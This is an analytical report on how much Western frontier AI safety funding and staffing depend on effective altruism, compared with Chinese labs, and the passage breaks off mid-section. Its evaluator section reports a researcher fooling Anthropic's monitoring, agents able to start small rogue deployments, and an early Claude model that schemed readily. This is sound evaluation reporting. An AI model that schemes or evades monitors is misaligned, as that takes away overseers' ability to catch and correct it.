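# How much Western frontier AI safety work depends on effective altruist people and money

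## What is the claim about effective altruism and Chinese labs, and how can it be tested?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2010, that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Its founders, including the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started with global poverty. They compared charities by how much good each did with a given sum, and pledged a share of their income to the best. Part of the movement now prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied EA as a kind of philanthropy and compared its work on AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how members justify where the money goes.

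The rationalist community is a network that overlaps with effective altruism and centers on the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of the arguments about AI catastrophe took shape there. Yudkowsky co-founded a small research institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. But within a few years he came to think that such a system would pursue whatever goals its makers had built into it, that those goals would probably be subtly wrong, and that nobody would be able to correct them afterwards. The institute turned to that problem. In 2009 he started LessWrong, partly to teach the habits of reasoning he thought people needed to weigh such arguments.

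Effective altruists came to AI by ranking causes on their scale, on how much effort others already devote to them, and on how far extra effort would help. Human extinction scores very high on scale. With eight billion people alive, a research programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives, before counting later generations. In the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on the danger from AI, so it ranked near the top for those who accepted the arguments of Yudkowsky and of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Many effective altruists did not accept those arguments and kept giving to malaria charities.

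These circles merged over time. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a single "AI safety epistemic community" that formed around effective altruism, existential risk studies and AI safety. Its members spread their ideas through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

Frontier safety work here means research, testing and company rules aimed at reducing the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models. Such harm includes loss of human control over a system, and help for someone building a weapon that could kill on a mass scale. Ordinary content moderation does not count. The term is narrower than "AI safety", which has no settled meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits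 badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk.

The choice of definition matters a good deal when assessing China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, points out that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by the term. A count that included political filters could show Chinese companies doing more "safety" than American ones. The claim about EA concerns catastrophe, so the narrow definition is the right test.

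### Who makes the claim

The claim, in short, is that Chinese AI labs do little about catastrophic risk because China has no effective altruist community. There is less written support for it than its popularity suggests, and much of that support comes from people who were arguing for something else.

Two LessWrong posts from spring 2023 are the usual starting point. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023) found that the EA, rationalist and AI safety forums in China consisted mostly of expatriates and people living outside the country, who wrote largely in English and repeated Western ideas. The only safety group that seemed significant was Anyuan (Concordia AI in English), which was then building up the field, not doing technical research. Lao Mein knew of one team working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users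 intend, and its founder was paying the costs personally. Lao Mein wrote of seeing "no field" after Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years on field-building.

In a follow-up on 22 May, *AI Safety in China* (2023), Lao Mein's best guess was that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists, and that fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment. Lao Mein called EA "a toxic brand in China" because Chinese people tended to find the idea of altruism itself naive or suspect.

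These are one person's impressions. One reader complained that the first post offered almost no evidence and no links. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, said that they knew many young Chinese people who shared values such as altruism, and that the country was too big to have a single mindset. A third, replying to the follow-up, blamed the scarcity of safety work almost entirely on the language barrier. The figures are also more than three years old, a long time in this field.

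Readers of the posts often miss that Lao Mein saw EA as an obstacle. "We don't need rationality or EA to get Chinese to care about AI safety," Lao Mein told commenters on the first post. Coworkers who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they would consider moving to a company that worked on it if the pay was good, then went back to their tasks. Lao Mein therefore proposed paying good researchers well to do alignment research and letting them tell their friends. On this account, China lacked money for alignment salaries, and any rich donor could have provided it, whether or not they were an effective altruist.

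Later forum posts make parts of the claim. *How Good Would a CCP Dominated AI Future Be* says that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters greatly, are far more prominent in the West than in China, though niche in both. The remark is part of a comparison of the moral values that might shape the far future and does not concern how companies test their models. alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, lists cultural obstacles to spreading rationalist and safety ideas there, including deep cynicism about other people's motives. alkjash, who left China at age four, labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes."

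The strongest current version of the claim comes from *Nathan Goes to China*, an Anthropic-sponsored episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In it, Nathan Labenz reported on two weeks he spent in China in July 2026. Labenz said that anyone in the United States can set up a nonprofit and pursue an odd idea without the government's permission; they "just need to convince one wealthy patron." He credited this freedom with producing the entire American AI safety community, which was extremely fringe at first and survived because a few philanthropists funded it. Chinese nonprofits need heavier official approval and are allowed a narrower range of activities, so nothing similar grew there.

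That argument is causal and includes a mechanism, but it is about patrons and the law of association. EA is relevant only because many of the patrons happened to be effective altruists. In the same episode, Labenz gave a reason to doubt that any patron was essential. He said Chinese researchers were publishing more and more on safety, and that this was "probably inevitable" because both countries are building the same technology and will run into the same problems.

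### What Nathan Lambert heard in Chinese labs

The other account in circulation is by Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds openly released language models at the institute Ai2. In spring 2026 he visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan, and in May he described the trip in his newsletter, Interconnects. A large share of the core contributors he met were still students. He admired their willingness to do unglamorous work and their freedom from what he called "philosophical chatter".

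When he asked about the economic effects of AI or its long-term social risks, far fewer of the researchers than he was used to at home had developed opinions or wanted to influence the outcome. They saw their role as building the best model. In long conversations with fluent English speakers, his more philosophical questions met "a simple confusion", as though he had made a category error. One researcher replied with the familiar saying that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

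Lambert first attributed this to "extreme humility", meaning that the researchers did not want to comment on matters outside their knowledge. On 7 May he withdrew that explanation. He wrote that humility could play a part, but that the habit also came from the system in which these scientists had grown up and trained, which he said does not encourage debate about how society should be structured or changed.

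The correction matters more than the anecdote because it affects whether an EA community could have made a difference. If the researchers had never met the questions, a community devoted to raising them might have helped. If they had learned that such questions are unwise to discuss, particularly with a foreign visitor, an EA group in Beijing would have faced the same constraint. One later case fits the second reading. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu imagined two futures under superhuman AI: communism, and a world where a few companies hold most of the resources. Liu was not confused by the philosophical question, but broke off the description of communism for fear that it would not clear the censors. A commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs Lambert visited likewise wrote that wider perspectives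 on science, politics and morality do come up there, but that an engineering mindset, and power, often overwhelm them.

Lambert's report is decent evidence about what young researchers discuss, but weak evidence about safety work. He never mentions EA, and his questions were about economics, society and how models should behave. He does not report asking which tests a lab runs before it releases a model. Staff can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without holding any view about the future of humanity, if their managers order it. The senior leaders Labenz met at one large Chinese technology company insisted forcefully that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological weapons.

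### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from the parts, it runs like this:

1. Western labs do more frontier safety work than Chinese labs.
2. EA people and EA money produced the difference.
3. Nothing else would have produced it.
4. China lacks EA and any substitute for it.

From these it would follow that Chinese labs do less because China has no effective altruists.

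Premise 1 is broadly right for safeguards on released models, although OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the American lead.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because China has few effective altruists but "any substitute" is a broad phrase. Most Chinese safety research comes out of universities, which in Labenz's judgement took up the subject faster than American universities did. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A national emergency plan from the same year put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, and a Chinese standards committee has named rogue replication and help with weapons of mass destruction as key concerns.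 In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival; jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and that it did not call for slowing down. Whether or not such official concern changes what a company does before a release, it shows that some people in China without EA ties have thought about the problem.

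Premises 2 and 3 concern the West and are the main subject here. The argument depends on premise 3 more than people notice. If EA money had paid for most early safety research, but commercial pressure or government demand would have led companies to the same tests two years later, EA would explain only a two-year head start. It would not explain why a Chinese lab that also has customers and a government still does little safety testing. The explanation would also have to cover why those other pressures had not worked there.

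Other explanations of the gap are on offer:

- Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can reuse American work on alignment and security, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*.
- Americans have long judged every AI development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence closer, and China's political leaders have not, in the view of Matt Sheehan, whom Thompson also interviewed.
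- The Chinese state has crushed the independent groups that might have put pressure on AI companies, as Wang argues.
- Chinese founders have learned from the fate of outspoken businessmen to leave the large questions about AI to the state, which is also Wang's argument.
- Beijing can believe that it would simply pull the plug on a rogue system and arrest those responsible, a confidence described in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).
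- Many Chinese people find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western, The Straits Times also reported.

Some of these explanations compete with the claim about EA, and others would also explain why EA is missing. If the state prevents independent groups from forming, it prevents both EA groups and their substitutes, so the lack of effective altruists and the lack of safety work have the same cause.

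Comparing China with the West cannot settle the matter, because the two differ in too many ways. It is better to make comparisons within the West, such as between developers with many EA ties and those with few. Britain and the Bay Area, which have large EA communities, can be compared with Japan and South Korea, which have small ones and count as Western here only by political alignment. Scientists who came to fear AI catastrophe after reading LessWrong can be compared with any who came to fear it independently. If premise 3 is true, frontier safety work should be scarce wherever EA ties are few.

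In any such comparison, a company with no effective altruists on its staff may have copied its tests from a company with many. Its safety work would then show that the practice can continue without EA, but not whether someone else would have invented it. Dates and documented borrowing help distinguish copying from independent invention, but they rarely settle the question completely.

### Channels and kinds of dependence

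Safety work can depend on EA through four channels:

- **Money** covers grants, donations and investments.
- **People** means founders, staff and board members who came through EA or rationalist networks.
- **Methods** are the techniques and concepts that safety teams use, such as tests of whether a model can help with a dangerous task.
- **Institutions** are the lasting bodies and arrangements: research nonprofits, training programmes, forums and the published rules by which a company governs its own models.

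Institutions need their own category because they outlast the people and grants that started them. The contrast with China is also clearest here. Western researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, while their Chinese counterparts mostly stayed in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that, by working outside academia, the Western researchers avoided its problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

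Within each channel, dependence can be of three kinds. Origin covers who paid first, who had the idea and who hired whom. Present upkeep is what would stop if EA people and money withdrew tomorrow. Counterfactual weight is how much the outcome would have differed without a given person, grant or investment, allowing for others who might have stepped in. Writers on both sides of the argument confuse these kinds. For example, people routinely use a claim about origin, "Effective altruists started it", as proof that the work would never have existed otherwise, or that it would collapse without them now.

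The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Harbour is a nonprofit that tests AI models for their developers. In 2019 an EA foundation gives Harbour its entire first budget of $2 million, and all four founders are effective altruists. By 2026 Harbour spends $30 million a year. Contracts with companies and governments provide $28.5 million of that, and the foundation provides $1.5 million. On money, Harbour scores 100% for origin and 5% for present upkeep. If the foundation left, Harbour would cut a project or two.

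Neither percentage measures the counterfactual weight. A university team may have been about to start the same work in 2021, in which case the foundation's money made the work start two years sooner and added whatever Harbour did better than that team would have done. Or nobody else may have been interested, in which case everything Harbour has done since depended on the original $2 million. To decide between these, we would need to look for other people who had the skills, motive and funds to do the work at the time.

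### Who counts as EA-linked

The answers also depend on who or what counts as EA-linked. In the strict sense, a person is EA-linked if they identify with EA, and an organisation is EA-linked if such people or bodies founded it or provide most of its funds. In the loose sense, a person or organisation is EA-linked if they have documented ties to EA or rationalist networks, such as a grant, a training programme or a former job, even if they don't accept the label.

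Suppose Harbour now has 60 staff. Six call themselves effective altruists, and another 27 once held a fellowship or a job that EA donors paid for. The strict share, which counts only the first group, is 10%, and the loose share, which counts both, is 55%. Both figures are correct, so people will quote the larger one to present Harbour as an EA outfit or the smaller one to defend it from that charge.

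The strict measure also changes over time because people who once identified as effective altruists increasingly describe themselves only as working on AI safety, a shift that *The Soul of EA Is in Trouble* compares to a tidal wave. Someone can drop out of the strict count from one year to the next while doing the same job. A falling strict share is therefore poor evidence that safety work has outgrown EA, unless new people have come in from elsewhere.

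The loose measure errs the other way, by including people whom EA funded but did not motivate. It counts an engineer who took a summer stipend from an EA-funded programme because no one else was paying for safety research, and who would have taken a government stipend just as gladly. Whether that engineer should count depends on which version of the claim is being tested. If the claim is that Chinese labs lack people with a particular moral conviction, the strict measure is the right one. If it is that they lack what Labenz described, patrons willing to pay for an unpopular idea, the stipend is relevant whatever the engineer believes.

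## How much of the money for AI safety comes from effective altruist donors?

Until about 2023, a few donors, nearly all with ties to effective altruism, paid for most AI safety research outside the companies. The sums were small. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post with data up to 2024, cites estimates of about $9 million in spending for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from EA donors in 2019. The 2019 estimate is based on the grants database of Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

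In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave about $4 million. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of that fund's income in 2022. A fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave roughly $32 million in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt.

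There were other rich donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. That was more than the whole AI safety field spent in 2017. In 2021 the institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total by the date of the post's count. These gifts show that Open Philanthropy was not the only possible patron, but because Tallinn co-founded the institute, they don't show that money would have reached AI safety without EA and rationalist networks.

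### The 2026 funder bulletin

Manifund, an online platform where donors publicly fund projects, keeps a running list of AI safety funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 1 November version has thirteen funders in its main table. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
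| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

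Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was the only funder that year without clear ties to EA or rationalist networks. On the loose definition, about 98% of the money was therefore EA-linked.

The strict share depends almost entirely on how one classifies Coefficient. It is at least 72% if Coefficient counts as an EA body and at most 26% if it doesn't, even with every smaller fund except Schmidt Sciences included. Comments by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) give some support to both classifications. He said that the EA label "has a lot of baggage" and that many staff come from outside the movement, but also that EA's goal is central to what Coefficient does and that it pays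 for much of EA's infrastructure.

In 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54%, although its giving more than doubles. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences together give $270 million, or 15% of the total. The GTR fund, set up by the German technology investor Jan Beckers, is a borderline case, but counting it as outside effective altruism barely changes the percentage.

Several of these figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's extrapolation from a statement in June that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November the foundation had published no list of recipients. Using $130 million instead lowers the outside share for 2026 to about 9%. Longview, which advises large donors, has since taken down the hiring page that gave its $200 million target. The bulletin's $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical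 Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists $25 million for the same year. Manifund describes such totals in Trace as best guesses, and AI assigns most of the labels that mark a grant as AI safety.

Some money is also counted twice. For instance, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. But even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were a repeat, the 2026 total would fall by less than 4%. The separate rows still make the field look more varied than it is, since Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the roughly $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round.

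Coefficient's figure, by contrast, is too low. Manifund added up two of its public grant lists, which lack some of its biggest grants, although one of them covers global catastrophic risks in general. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, which would make its share 69%. An earlier outside estimate was also well short. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated 2024 spending by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, at $63.6 million, while the grantmaker now puts it at $168 million. Some of that gap must come from different definitions of AI safety.

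None of this changes the main result, which is that EA-linked donors supplied nearly all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 and still supply most of it. They are also giving faster. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A typical grant there now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went through 12 days after the first conversation. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world direct AI safety grants.

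The table's larger flaw is that it has no rows for governments, universities or the research budgets of AI companies, which are the most likely sources of money without EA ties. Manifund left them out because it wrote the table for people seeking grants or looking for somewhere to donate.

### Governments, companies and other foundations since 2023

Britain has done more than any other government. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests models and funds outside research. Its Alignment Project opened in summer 2025 with a little over £15 million. A forum writer said in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* that this did not seem huge, and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from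 OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

The project pays up to £1 million to researchers in many disciplines, including information theory, game theory and cognitive science. The UK AI Security Institute lists the project's backers, which include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the EA-linked funders in Manifund's table. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is more than four times as big as the project's £27 million (about $36 million at current exchange rates).

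A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds high-risk research and runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and people who study how such systems would fit into society.

Britain announced roughly £600 million ($800 million) for AI security in October 2026, far more than these sums. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the biggest part goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Counting the whole $800 million as AI safety money for 2026 would be far too generous, because a vaccine stockpile, for example, would protect people from an engineered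 virus whether or not AI helped to design it, and wouldn't make any model safer. Counting it all would raise the share from outside EA circles from 15% to about 40%. Still, the government announced more money in one day than all the philanthropists in the table gave in 2025.

American science agencies have spent less. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024 on safety research, including work on robustness and the inner workings of models. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that. AI Forge, a newer programme the foundation runs with the military research agency DARPA, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

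The companies have also paid for outside research. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund was chiefly for tests of dangerous capabilities and other evaluations, and now appears to be winding down. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the philanthropic partners as the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

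Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 academic projects in February 2025 and later added 21 more, but did not publish the total for those. It has since sought proposals on trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the safety of many AI systems acting together. None of its money comes from EA donors, but two of the five people on the programme's advisory board have clear ties to EA: Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

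The OpenAI Foundation could eventually become a much larger funder than the others. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and owns a 26% stake in it, worth about $130 billion in October 2026 by the figures in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The foundation's AI resilience team, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of its work is frontier safety. The foundation has recruited the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient, but to work on curing diseases.

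EA-linked people or funds are involved in almost all of these efforts, usually as minority partners, but this doesn't show that they control them. Britain could have paid for alignment research without a few million pounds from a private fund, and nothing suggests the Alignment Project would close without that money. Government programmes now hardly depend on EA to keep running. It is harder to judge whether they would have started, or grown as large, without it. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money for the National Science Foundation programme, but the size of that contribution doesn't show whether it enlarged something the agency was going to do anyway or was the reason the agency took up the subject.

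### What the companies spend on their own research

The largest missing item is probably the companies' spending on their own safety staff. The post *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated this spending for about 2023 by multiplying the guessed size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That was about 40% of what Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave in the same year.

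The estimate assumed safety teams of 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 10 to 40 at Anthropic, which then had 164 employees. The estimate is long out of date, and the post called it conservative because companies spend far more than nonprofits on computing.

The same method can also estimate how many safety staff the companies would need for their spending to match the donors'. At $600,000 per person, the highest cost the post used, the $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025 would pay for about 940 people across all the companies, and the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would pay for about 3,100. The real break-even numbers are lower, perhaps much lower, because pay at the leading companies has gone up and safety experiments can use a great deal of computing power. In-house spending quite plausibly already exceeds all the philanthropy of 2025, but the answer depends on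 whose work counts as safety work. The same engineer may both test a model for deception and make it follow instructions more reliably, which helps sales.

Anthropic similarly says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because such research has commercial value as well as public benefit. To the extent that this is true, customers and investors have a reason to keep paying for some safety research even if every EA donor left. They have less reason to pay for work that might show a product should not go on sale, or for research that would mainly help a competitor.

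### Money from AI companies' own shares

People who own shares in AI companies are promising to give away much of their wealth, which may soon close the gap between EA donors' money and company money. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public a month later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 5% is worth about $75 billion.

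The fund is for purposes other than AI safety. Anthropic says it might, for example, make large donations to ordinary nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company owns the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

Personal pledges are more likely to reach AI safety organisations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, though the promise isn't legally binding. About half the employees take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for some early hires. In total, roughly 20% of the company's shares are meant for the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares are worth about $300 billion at the listing price. If the holders paid out 10%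 of that each year and 5% of the payout went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.5 billion a year, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

Much of this money would still be at least loosely linked to EA. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to the movement. Smith expects the new wealth to flow mainly through the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient, which he calls a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger insisted that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

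One worry is that if AI safety relied on this money, the companies' shareholders would be paying for checks on their own companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. The article cites a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who valued the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion in total. Paid out at 10% a year, that comes to $37 billion for all causes. Ransohoff's own model gives nearly $100 billion if valuations double and donors give faster, but the forecast could fall just as far if share prices dropped.

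This is still mostly a future risk. Only the OpenAI Foundation's grants, about 13% of the 2026 total, visibly come straight from a frontier developer's equity. Coefficient's main source is still the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook, although he and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. A fall in AI shares next year would hurt the field's plans for growth more than its existing payroll. But Coefficient says it is already enlarging organisations, partly so that they can absorb the expected new money, and salaries that depend on that money will be hard to pay if it never arrives.

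A subtler danger is that grantees hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff have a reason to soften their criticism of the company, however its shares are doing.

Some funders have rules about independence. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds. The rule covers only Coefficient's own investments, so it can still take donations from people who work at AI companies. Astralis goes further and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, which excludes the group that may soon have the most to give. It pools money from more than a dozen donors to fund safety work in Europe and Asia, including China, and hopes to raise about $100 million this year.

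## Who pays for the outside groups that test frontier models?

A donor's ties to AI companies matter most when the money goes to external evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. The best-known evaluators are small nonprofits that began with effective altruist money. Several now have other income, and governments have set up their own testers. But nearly all of these groups need developers to give them access to unreleased models.

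### What an evaluator does for a developer

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. In February and March 2026 it examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write while working, and private information such as how staff used agents. METR then gave the models long tasks. In one benchmark, built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents finished some programs that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model,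 and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also covered their notes.

METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. METR (2026) said the companies could decide which of their private evidence it published but had no editorial control. In the public report, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from a company actively looking for it.

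Most evaluations are narrower. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model with access to its reasoning, and OpenAI answered METR's "assurance checklist" (METR, 2025). Evaluators also review developers' written arguments that their models are safe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic.

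An evaluator can try to persuade a developer before a release or criticise it afterwards, but cannot stop the release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. In spring 2026 METR judged that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to cover them.

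METR said in a statement, reposted as *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should describe it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its early tests of those models were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and it had no right to disclose what it found.

An evaluator needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In late 2025, METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside several American models (METR, 2025).

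### METR's donors

METR's origins are clearly linked to effective altruism. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the team. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The team became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

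METR's first large grant of its own came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR shared about $38 million with RAND, an American research institute, and received roughly $17 million of it. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would test whether AI systems can act autonomously, while RAND would concentrate on misuse.

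METR now lists a wide range of donors, including three large American foundations (Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences), the UK AI Security Institute, and individuals such as Dylan Field, who co-founded the design company Figma. Its EA-linked donors include Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis, and Effektiv Spenden, a German effective giving organisation. METR also gets a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical help.

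METR's list does not give the amount each donor gave, so it does not show how much of the money is EA-linked. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million and its operating budget at $8.2 million, and says no single source provided half of the revenue. If that is right, METR could carry on without any one donor, perhaps with a smaller programme. It could probably also survive the loss of Coefficient Giving, which is much less certain for some of its peers.

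METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that developers provide this access for evaluations and that several also provide it for METR's other research. METR also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier rule seems to have allowed them, except from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes once held OpenAI shares, and in 2021, when she could not yet sell them, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their value.

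### The other nonprofit evaluators

Redwood Research depends far more on one donor. Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito founded it in 2021, and it works on "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts about $25 million in past grants from Open Philanthropy. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop overstates the change in its funding, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor commits it, but it still shows how few donors Redwood had. Its assets had fallen to $6.5 million, enough for a little over two years at the 2024 rate of spending.

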